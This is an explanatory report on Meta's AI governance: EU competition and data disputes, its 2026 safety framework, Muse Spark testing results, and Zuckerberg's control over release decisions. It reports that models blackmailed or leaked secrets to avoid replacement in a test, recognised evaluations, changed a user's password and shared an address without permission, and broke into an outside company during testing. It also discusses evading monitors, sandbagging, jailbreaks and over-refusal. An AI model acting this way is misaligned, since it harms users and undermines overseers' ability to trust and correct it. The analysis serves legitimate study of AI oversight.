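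EU competition law prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their chatbots strained its systems. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) notes that OpenAI had reported 50 million people using ChatGPT on WhatsApp. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so OpenAI could manage without those on WhatsApp, but smaller services such as Luzia and Poke had much more to lose.

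Italy was the first to order Meta to suspend the ban, in December 2025, while it investigated. Meta exempted Italian users, and Brazil also obtained an exemption. The European Commission had opened a case on 4 December. In February it threatened an emergency order, and Meta then let rivals back in for a fee.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said competitors could not afford the fee. At a hypothetical 5 cents per reply, a chatbot company would pay €10 a month for a user who received 200 replies, on top of the cost of running the model, and few free services could survive that expense.

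On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission rarely uses such interim measures, because it has to show both a probable breach and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. But ordinary cases can take many years, as did the one over Google's shopping results, which lasted from 2010 to 2024.

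A company normally has to share something with its rivals only if they can't compete without it. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the standard can be lower here because Meta took away access it had already given. Klotz and Rama, writing under the same title, still expect the final decision to depend on whether chatbot companies really need WhatsApp. ChatGPT's success outside the app is good evidence in Meta's favor that they don't.

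Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for free, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). But under the old terms, WhatsApp charged businesses mainly for unprompted messages, while replies to customers, which make up most of what a chatbot sends, were free.

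ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by July, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026). If Meta disobeys the order, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual revenue, or about $20 billion based on 2025 revenue.

### What Meta kept out of Europe

In July 2024, a month after pausing its training plans, Meta said it would also withhold its multimodal Llama models, which accept images as well as text, from the EU. It cited the "unpredictable" regulatory environment and told Axios that its concern was data protection, not the AI Act.

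| Product | First release | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025, text only |
| Llama 3.2 (models that accept images) | September 2024 | No licence for people or companies based there |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | No licence for people or companies based there |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Same day |
| Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | Same day |

The dates for the two Muse models come from Meta's summaries for the Commission, including the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image. They are the dates Meta put each model on the European market, but some features based on the models may not have been available there.

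Meta's claim that regulation delays useful products is partly true. Europeans waited 18 months for an assistant that Americans already had, and Meta could not know in 2024 whether regulators would accept its training plans. Google also delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after the Irish regulator asked questions, and Apple held back AI features in 2024, blaming the EU's Digital Markets Act.

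But Meta's later actions contradicted its explanation for the delay. In June 2024 it said that without Europeans' posts it could offer them only a "second-rate experience", and so could not launch Meta AI in Europe yet. Nine months later, with the training pause still in force, it launched the assistant in the EU using a model that had not been trained on European users' posts.

The Llama restriction looks even more like a bargaining tactic. It stopped a start-up in Paris from building on Llama 4 but let people in Paris use an American company's product built on the same model. This did nothing to protect the privacy of Europeans whose data might be in the model, but it hurt European developers, who were well placed to complain to their governments. In September 2024 Meta organised an open letter in which companies including Spotify and Ericsson warned that Europe was missing out on open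 and multimodal AI. Meta may also have wanted to limit its legal risk, but OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral were offering image-processing models in the EU under the same laws.

By the time Muse Spark came out, Meta had a paid product and, at least temporarily, permission to proceed with its training. The AI Act's duties for new models had been in force for eight months, and they did not stop Meta from launching in Europe on the first day.

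## Who does safety work at Meta, and what can they stop?

Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of Meta's models comes from Meta's own staff, though the EU's AI Office can now order tests of the models. These staff work in Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) under Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, who is in charge of building the models and also approves their release.

### From Responsible AI to MSL

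Meta formed a Responsible AI team in 2019 to study problems such as algorithms that treat some groups unfairly. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the team and sending most of its members to the GenAI organization. Layoffs had already shrunk the team that year. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could change anything.

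Specialists who sit with the people building a product can catch problems early, but they also answer to a manager who wants to ship it. In GenAI they did some careful work. For Llama 3.1, Meta ran an uplift study in which pairs of volunteers had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using the model. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. Nine months later, Meta released Llama 4 with a few paragraphs, without scores, about tests for severe risks.

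Meta reviews ordinary product changes separately, for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet before launch. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, but NPR reported that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Software may apply rules more consistently than a tired reviewer, but this system would rely on the product team's answers, which may leave out risks the team hasn't noticed.

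The MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team and the AI Security Team now write the safety reports on Meta's models. The contact for the first report, in April 2026, was Summer Yue, who had run a safety and evaluation lab at Scale AI, Wang's old company. By July the contact was Nathaniel Li, the lead author of a widely used set of test questions about dangerous knowledge.

A Director of Alignment and Risk manages the process under Wang's supervision. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the director's title but not their name. It promises the director enough people, money and computing power, but doesn't specify amounts. In November 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Wang wrote, without giving a figure, that Meta was "investing more in safety every day".

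### What changed in the 2026 framework

Meta published its first rules for catastrophic risks, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and replaced them on 7 April 2026. Both versions sort models into three levels of risk before safeguards:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main question | Would the model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe? | Would it "substantially contribute" to one? |
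| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

The new question covers more models. If an attacker lacks three skills and a model supplies one of them, the model contributes substantially to the attack but doesn't uniquely enable it. Meta now has to take such a model seriously, but it has also weakened the consequences. The change for high-risk models is smaller than the table suggests, because the old version already let Meta release a model after reducing its risk to moderate. At the critical level, Meta has dropped an explicit promise to stop.

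A model is now critical if further development could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or if its release would uniquely enable one and no safeguard could prevent that. Meta may continue developing such a model only after reducing the risk to moderate. It also promises to protect the model's weights from theft, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The commercial condition would allow Meta to put a deadline ahead of security.

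Loss of control means people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, and can't regain that ability. Meta measures two ways this could begin. A model might become impossible to test reliably before release, or it might evade or disable the software that monitors it afterwards. A model might also break out of its computer system or copy itself elsewhere, which Meta lists as a subject for more research.

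The framework deliberately leaves out many serious harms. It covers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. Gradual harm to teenagers from chatbots doesn't qualify, so Meta deals with it through its ordinary product reviews.

### Muse Spark, from test to release

Meta began by testing what Muse Spark could do without safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model did substantially better than human experts on practical questions about biology and laboratory work. Meta also tested it on tasks that normally stop people from making or using a weapon, and it scored 66.7 on the chemical tasks, 50.0 on the biological ones and 92.0 on carrying out an attack. An unnamed open-weight model scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0, so much of this ability was already available to anyone who could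 download that model.

Wang and the director set the risk level. Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model as high risk. It rated the risk in the other two domains as moderate or lower. For example, Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the security puzzles in the Cybench test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%.

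Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters, and set up monitoring to find users who kept trying. With these safeguards, the product refused 98.0% of requests in BioTIER, a test about biological weapons, and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents. Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower based on this evidence. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff took part in the review, and Meta released the model in its assistant on 8 April.

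The refusal rate is far above the 80% that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable BioTIER score. But when testers use known tricks to get around refusals, the example requires a safe answer only 40% of the time, which is a low minimum for questions about biological weapons. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, an attacker who tries three times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Meta can set a higher standard for a more dangerous model, and monitoring might catch the attacker after the first attempt.

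Muse Spark also refused more BioTIER requests than GPT-5.4 (75.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.2%), but the comparison was unequal. Meta tested its own model with the product's safeguards on, but tested its competitors' models through developer interfaces, without any extra protections their apps may have.

Another result should have worried Meta more. In the Agentic Misalignment test, a model working for a fictional company can blackmail someone or leak secrets to avoid being replaced or to pursue its goal. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta published an example limit of 50% the day before it released the model, when it had probably seen this score or one close to it. Meta concluded that the behaviour was acceptable but needed monitoring, partly because Muse Spark was poor at pursuing a hidden goal alongside its assigned task.

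Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on release day, said the results showed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". The full safety report, dated 28 April, 20 days later, was less flattering. Repeated attacks by another language model succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

### Who approves a release

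The framework first lets Wang, the chief AI officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a release. But its accountability section requires Wang's approval and puts the director under his supervision. The director can recommend a delay, but nothing in the framework lets the director block a release that Wang wants.

The advantage of this arrangement is that Wang controls the chips and researchers needed to fix a problem, and he can't blame another department if he ignores one. But he also most needs new models to succeed. He joined Meta to close the gap with OpenAI and Google, and a month's delay counts against him more than a small chance of disaster does.

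Meta also describes "lines of defense", in which product teams manage their own risks and a separate governance function periodically reviews how they do it. Every new launch needs a risk review, and the board oversees compliance. These checks can catch a team that skips a step, but they are less useful if everyone follows the procedure and Wang makes a bad judgement, since the framework gives the governance function no veto. Approval by several departments doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had signed off on the 2025 chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

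OpenAI also leaves release decisions to its executives, with an internal safety group to advise them and a board committee to oversee them. In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced a role for Meta's board.

### Later models

Muse Spark Contemplating, released in Meta's assistant in June, has several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) kept the same risk ratings after a smaller set of tests. BioTIER refusals fell slightly, to 95.4%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, fell from 89.1% to 82.5%. Meta did not repeat the tests in which a model carries out cyberattacks, reasoning that people could use this version only in a chat window, without the software tools such attacks need. That reasoning is sensible as long as Meta doesn't add the tools later.

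Meta did add them for Muse Spark 1.1 in July, when it began selling access to developers. These are some of the scores, in percent, from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026):

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses biological-weapons requests (BioTIER) | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 |
| Stays honest under pressure (MASK) | 89.1 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
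| Takes harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gives in to jailbreaks (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Obeys instructions hidden by an attacker (AgentDojo) | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Solves security puzzles (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |

The new version was much safer on most of these measures but also much better at hacking. Its higher Cybench score matters because, under the framework, Meta uses results on simple security challenges to decide which models to test further. A model gets ten tries at each challenge, and if it solves at least 75% of any category, Meta provisionally calls it high risk and tests it on realistic targets. With ten tries, a model that has a 20% chance of solving a challenge each time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once.

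Muse Spark 1.1 was still weak at harder attacks, succeeding in 0.8% of attempts on ExploitGym and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 14.8% and 26.0% for GPT-5.5. The safety staff were still more cautious than those two scores alone would have required. Meta said it couldn't rule out high cybersecurity risk, and it added safeguards before selling access.

Safeguards also make a product less useful. The first Muse Spark refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and 30.3% in the default mode of Meta's assistant, which has all the extra protections. A company whose security engineers are refused that often will look for another tool, so Meta has a commercial reason to loosen the filters.

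Meta again could not rule out that its model, Muse Wonder, would pose high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, Help Net Security reported at the October launch. Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower. It called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date", but released it with a shorter model card and said the full safety report would be available soon.

### A model that recognises tests

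Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined Muse Spark before release. While working through problems, the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo found the highest rate of this "evaluation awareness" that it had seen in any model.

A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at its normal rate. Then

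measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the real rate of misbehaviour is 10% and the model recognises a fifth of the tests, researchers will measure 8%, which is close enough to be useful. If it recognises nine-tenths of them, they will measure 1% and may think the problem has almost gone.

Meta found that Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of its answers on public benchmarks but only 2.0% on the company's own tests. The model may have seen public tests, or discussions of them, during training. In a follow-up covering 20 evaluations, Meta found that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release.

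These figures count only suspicions that the model stated, so the true share could be higher. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make an entire evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Its researchers also tested a version without safety training, which gave them some protection against a model that hides its abilities, and they did not find sufficient evidence of deliberate underperformance.

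I would therefore trust the high-risk findings more than the reassuring ones, since a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. The private tests should also count for more than the public ones. Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, but that test is public, so the drop could reflect either better values or a model that has learned what the test looks like. Muse Spark 1.1 also scored 55.1% on a test of situational awareness, up from 29.3% for its predecessor.

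Meta also tested Muse Spark on PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 scenarios that give a model simulated access to dangerous tools and pressure it to use them. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark was less inclined to choose harmful actions than leading models. The university developed the benchmark with Scale AI, in which Meta owns a 49% stake, so the evidence is not fully independent.

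### The test that reached a real company

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, citing The Information, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment. Meta did not name the company.

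Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for Meta, had set up the test incorrectly and left the model connected to the internet, so the model did not have to break out of a closed environment to get online. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes the firm as saying there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents in tests with Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems. The models had treated real computers as part of a fictional exercise and mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. If Meta's model made the same mistake, the incident is little evidence of whether it would deliberately try to escape human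 control.

The break-in does show that a model can be dangerous despite scoring near zero on the hardest hacking tests, since many real companies are easier targets. Meta learned of it from Irregular, so its own staff had apparently not been watching the test closely enough to notice. A source told Gold that some tests allow limited internet access to be more realistic. During those tests, someone at Meta should be able to see every outside computer the model contacts and cut the connection.

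Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. Under its framework, it must also update a model's safety report after a major incident that materially changes the assessment.

### Why Meta delayed Muse, and why it stopped waiting

Meta's leaders often cite the delayed launch of the Muse agent as proof that they put safety first. "I held Muse back for a few months," Zuckerberg said in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. He said Meta had a good version earlier but wanted to get privacy and security right. Staff had been using the agent since early 2026, and Sheasha reports that Meta strengthened it after attacks by its own testers and by researchers in a private bug-bounty programme.

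The decision to end the delay looks less careful. In August Zuckerberg met Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, to discuss Instinct, a 14-person start-up whose agent was becoming popular. According to The Indian Express's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, which relies on three people with knowledge of the meeting, Zuckerberg decided Muse was ready despite the risks. Wang and Friedman knew of recent problems in tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September.

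Meta denies that pressure from Instinct drove the decision. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can spend months fixing a product and still release it with known problems. The Indian Express has reported few safety problems so far among 1.8 million daily users, although Muse once gave a user's address to a Facebook Marketplace seller without permission.

According to both accounts, Zuckerberg made the decision himself. The catastrophic-risk framework would not have prevented the launch, because a changed password is not among the risks it covers.

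### What safety staff have changed

Safety work has changed how Meta releases its models. The high-risk findings led Meta to strengthen refusals and monitoring. An outside team found weaknesses in Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. In 2023 Meta held back one size of Llama 2 because it had not had time to test that model.

None of these cases shows that safety staff can stop a release that Wang or Zuckerberg wants. Staff may have stopped one privately, since companies rarely announce products they abandon. Meta could provide better evidence, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing what the director recommended for each model and whether Wang agreed.

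### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Its December 2025 index gave Meta a D, Google DeepMind a C, and Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each. SaferAI, a French non-profit that looks more narrowly at how companies manage risk, gave Meta 22% in July 2025, compared with 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI and 20% for Google DeepMind.

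Both ratings predate the new framework and the Muse models. Meta has since published long test reports that include embarrassing results, so it would now deserve more credit for information sharing. Its governance has improved less, because the new framework names the people responsible but doesn't make them independent of one another.

Meta also says it consults outsiders. Zuckerberg wrote in September that independent experts and critics were reviewing MSL's work, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Contemplating report names organisations that helped with its biological and chemical tests, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Faculty. These organisations can improve the tests, but the framework gives them no say over release.

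### Three promises

In the April framework, Meta promised to publish a model spec describing how each model should behave on matters such as honesty and accepting shutdown. Some such document exists, because Meta tested Muse Spark against what it called an "internal behavior specification", but an internal document doesn't fulfil the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs, so outsiders can compare how a model behaves with how its developer says it should.

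Meta's second promise was to assess the risks of models it uses only internally and, "as appropriate", send summaries to the relevant authorities. These models matter most if AI begins to automate AI research. Meta did not promise to publish the summaries, so the public can't check whether they exist. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives Meta a legal reason to write them.

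Meta said it was developing a way for employees to report violations of the framework or serious dangers to the public, anonymously if they wished. It already had a general whistleblower policy, but in April the new protocol was still a plan. The protocol would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation and keep them informed about what happened next. All reports would go to the internal governance function, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and Wang, the chief AI officer, even if the complaint was that Wang had approved a dangerous model.

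## Who can overrule Mark Zuckerberg on AI?

Alexandr Wang approves Meta's model releases, but he works for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Zuckerberg also chairs the board of directors, whose job is to supervise him, and his shares carry enough votes to elect all the other directors.

### How 14% of the shares gives 61% of the votes

Meta has two classes of shares with the same claim on its profits. Class A shares, which anyone can buy on the Nasdaq, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares.

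Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which gives the results of the annual meeting on 27 May, counted 342.3 million Class B shares there. Together with the Class A shares present, they held 92.19% of all possible votes. If no Class B shares were missing, Meta had about 2,197 million Class A shares in total. Class B's share of the equity was then

342.3 / (342.3 + 2,197) = 13.5%

and its share of the votes was

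3,423 / (3,423 + 2,197) = 60.9%

Zuckerberg holds slightly more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

At ten votes per share, one-eleventh of the equity (9.1%) carries half the votes. Zuckerberg could sell almost a third of his shares and still have as many votes as everyone else combined, even though Class B shares normally convert to Class A when he sells them.

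This majority lets him choose the directors and defeat any shareholder proposal. He can also block changes to Meta's charter, including one that would take away his extra votes. He can't change the charter alone, because under the law of Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, the board has to propose a change before shareholders vote on it.

Shareholders don't vote on which models Meta releases or how many chips it buys. Zuckerberg makes those decisions as chief executive. The board could legally remove him from that job, but he could then vote out the directors who removed him.

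### What the other shareholders want

At the May meeting, all ten shareholder proposals failed. Meta doesn't publish results by share class, but we can estimate how the other shares voted by assuming that every Class B share followed the board's advice and voted no. The proposal for one vote per share received 1,312.7 million votes in favour and 3,647.7 million against. Subtracting the 3,423.1 million Class B votes leaves 224.6 million against, so an estimated 85% of the other votes supported it.

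| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |

The first proposal suggested phasing out the extra votes within seven years. The second, in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asked Meta to report votes separately for each share class, which would have made estimates like these unnecessary from 2027. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged other shareholders to support it, but the board replied that Meta already disclosed enough.

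Outside shareholders want more power over Meta, but most did not want to use it on AI. Both AI proposals would have failed even if Zuckerberg had not voted. Support can also fall quickly. *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) calculates that a 2025 proposal about online hate won more than 46% of the votes cast by independent shareholders. A similar proposal in 2026 won about 21% when Class B shares are excluded.

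The election of directors shows Zuckerberg's power more plainly. John Elkann, who runs the Agnelli family's holding company, Exor, joined Meta's board with the fight promoter Dana White and the investor Charlie Songhurst. Meta (2025) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that the three would help with the "massive opportunities ahead" in AI and other areas. Elkann kept his seat in May 2026 even though, assuming all Class B shares backed him, 56% of the other votes went against him. The vote totals don't include investors' reasons, but investors often oppose directors who they think have too many other jobs.

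### Directors and the courts

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists eleven of the company's twelve directors as independent. That standard mainly concerns jobs and business ties with the company, so a director can meet it and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg's votes. The board also has close ties to management. Dina Powell McCormick left the board to become one of Meta's top executives.

The board has broad legal power over AI. It could refuse to pay for a data centre or order Wang to hold back a model. In 2025 it created a risk and strategy committee, as well as an audit and privacy committee that oversees how Meta uses data for AI. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, told shareholders that the board had overseen Meta's investments in AI talent, models and infrastructure, but he did not mention any plan it had rejected. The board can't use Zuckerberg's pay to influence him, because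 he takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or new shares.

In 2016 a committee of independent directors negotiated with Zuckerberg over his own power. He wanted Facebook to issue new non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his wealth and keep control. The committee agreed, and his votes were enough to pass the plan. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and their filings showed that Marc Andreessen, a member of the committee, had been advising Zuckerberg by text message while the committee was supposed to be bargaining with him. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Andreessen is still on the board as an independent director.

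A shareholder lawsuit can stop Zuckerberg when he benefits at the other shareholders' expense. It is much less useful against a dangerous AI model, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by the investor James McRitchie, who argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its products did to the rest of the economy, where most shareholders also have money. The judge held that directors must look after shareholders' investment in Meta itself. A shareholder could sue if the directors ignored a risk that might ruin Meta, but probably only after the harm had happened, and would normally have to prove bad faith.

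Governments and injured people can use other laws to challenge Meta's decisions. New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors is the clearest case of a court overruling Meta on what its AI may do.

### The privacy order

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy agreement and imposed a new order, which took effect in 2020 and lasts 20 years. Before Meta launches or changes a product, it must review the risks to users' privacy and write down its decision. An outside assessor checks the privacy programme every two years. Zuckerberg must personally certify that Meta is complying, and a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties.

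The order applies to AI products that use people's data, as nearly all of Meta's do. It requires Meta to review them for privacy risks but leaves the decision to go ahead with the company. If Meta finds a risk, it can add some safeguards and proceed. The order doesn't cover a model that helps someone make a weapon without using anyone's personal data. Meta also has a lot of freedom in how it carries out reviews, as its plan to automate most of its product reviews shows.

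In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully and proposed stricter terms. The terms would have barred Meta from launching products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme was sound, giving an outsider something close to a veto. Meta fought the proposal in court, and that September it introduced Meta AI and its first AI characters.

Shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors to recover the money Facebook had lost over its privacy failures. The defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, for $190 million, less than 4% of the original fine.

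### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is a separate body of outside experts that Meta launched in 2020 and funds through a trust. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg’s “updated” recipe for Meta* explains that Zuckerberg created it so that users could appeal content decisions. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but its advice on wider policy isn't binding. It has no say over how Meta trains a model or when Meta releases one.

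The Oversight Board has influenced Meta's treatment of AI-generated content. In February 2024 it agreed with Meta that an altered video of President Biden could stay up. Meta's rule at the time covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said, and this video had been edited without AI. But the board called the rule incoherent and recommended labels. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated images, audio and video.

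Meta chose to follow that advice and gave up little by adding labels. Meta's *Governance Innovation* describes the Oversight Board as a first step and promises to explore further ways to "democratize and distribute power". The company could give the board authority over chatbot rules without any change in the law.

### Money and staff

Investors can put pressure on Zuckerberg by selling their shares or refusing to lend to Meta, but they can't give him orders. In October 2022, when he was spending heavily on virtual reality, Meta forecast even higher spending and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Two weeks later he announced 11,000 job cuts, and Meta then lowered its planned capital spending for 2023. A low share price reduces Zuckerberg's own fortune and the value of Meta engineers' pay, which is largely in shares.

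Investors have had less effect on his AI spending. Meta (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its costs rose 55% from a year earlier and its operating profit fell 8%. Its operating margin fell from 43% to 31%. Even so, CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* put its capital budget for the year at $145 billion.

Lenders could gain more influence over Zuckerberg. Griffin and Wagner report that Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, may eventually cost more than $250 billion, three times the cash and securities Meta had in September. In October 2025 funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80% of a $27 billion joint venture to build the site. If they or later investors lost confidence, Meta would have to slow down or pay much more for financing. But because lenders care about repayment, they would probably object to an empty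 data centre sooner than to a dangerous model that sold well.

Employees have no formal say. Their petition against keystroke recording won small concessions, and Meta suspended the programme only after the internal data leak. Researchers at TBD Lab have more leverage than most employees because there are few of them and competitors want to hire them. If half of the people who train Muse refused to work on a model, Zuckerberg would have a serious problem. One researcher who resigns over safety is easier to replace, and leaves fewer people at Meta who share that concern.

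### The August 2026 reform

In his August essay, Zuckerberg announced a new check on model releases. InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026) reports that Meta's board of directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and examine whether each release meets them. His reason, according to Reporter.gr, is that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence develops. He wants other laboratories to adopt similar structures.

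Meta's directors could already stop a release, because the law lets them overrule the chief executive on anything. The reform could still make a difference by requiring them to look at each model. Wang would have to explain a bad test result to people who don't work for him, and a director who approved the release anyway would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

If the directors review a model only after its release, or if Zuckerberg may go ahead when they find that it fails the criteria, their review is only advice. To give them a veto, the rules would have to require Meta to wait for their approval, even for models that it uses only internally.

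The directors would need expert help. They include the heads of Stripe, Dropbox, DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a former McKinsey partner and eBay's finance chief. None of them works mainly on AI safety. A director without that background might not question Meta's example limit of 50% for harmful actions in the Agentic Misalignment test. If Wang's staff choose the tests, suggest the limits and write the summary, the board may see only what the staff think is important.

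Zuckerberg's voting power is a deeper problem. Axios calls Meta's board "independent", but he chairs it, and under Delaware law a shareholder with most of the votes can normally remove annually elected directors without giving a reason. In its privacy order, the FTC tried to prevent this kind of pressure by allowing only a supermajority of the board to dismiss a member of the privacy committee.

Meta could go further on AI by adding a rule to its charter that removing a director takes two-thirds of the votes. Zuckerberg has about 61%, so to remove a director who had blocked a model, he would need roughly 15% of the votes that other people hold. For the rule to protect that director, Zuckerberg would also have to lose the power to replace them at the next annual meeting. Neither change can happen unless he votes for it.

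Meta released the Muse agent four weeks after the essay, and Zuckerberg reportedly made the decision himself. The new process may not have applied, because Muse is a product built on a model rather than a model itself. Muse Wonder, which followed in October, is the kind of release the process was meant for. The best evidence that the reform works would be a published account of what the directors asked about such a model and whether they changed anything.

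### Is it better for one person to decide?

Meta's board defends the two share classes by saying they let the company focus on the long term. FAIR, which spent years on research with no product in sight, is a good example. Zuckerberg can also change course quickly. He replaced the leadership of Meta's language-model work within months of Llama 4's failure, and he moved from open models to closed ones and partly back in little more than a year. A chief executive with less control might have spent that time persuading directors and large investors.

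Zuckerberg's control could also make Meta's AI safer. Shareholders can't fire him for losing a few months' revenue, so he can delay a product, as he did with Muse. The AI votes in May give little reason to think other shareholders would make him more careful. With equal votes, they might push him to release models sooner to pay for the data centres.

But Zuckerberg is as free to go ahead as he is to wait, and nobody inside Meta can correct him if he misjudges a risk. His long-term investments don't always pay off. Reality Labs, the virtual-reality division, accounted for 18% of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Meta is rich enough to survive many mistakes of that size, but the public might not be able to recover from a mistake with a dangerous AI system.

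Supporters of founder control also say, correctly, that it makes clear who is responsible for Meta's decisions, but hardly anyone apart from governments and courts can hold Zuckerberg accountable for them. Meta warns investors that if he dies, his shares will go to people or organisations he has chosen, so someone with none of his experience could inherit much of his power.

Zuckerberg has argued against a single company or government controlling superintelligence. Platformer quotes his claim that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". That is also the best argument against his own control over AI at Meta, where most of the institutions that could check him either depend on his votes or have no authority over the release of a model.

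## Does Meta's social media record predict its conduct with AI?

Because so few people can overrule Zuckerberg, his past decisions may be the best guide to his next ones. Critics therefore judge Meta's AI plans by its record with Facebook and Instagram. Zuckerberg still runs the company, advertising still brings in nearly all its revenue, and safety staff still advise executives who can ignore them. If these conditions led to Meta's choices about social media, they should lead to similar ones about AI.

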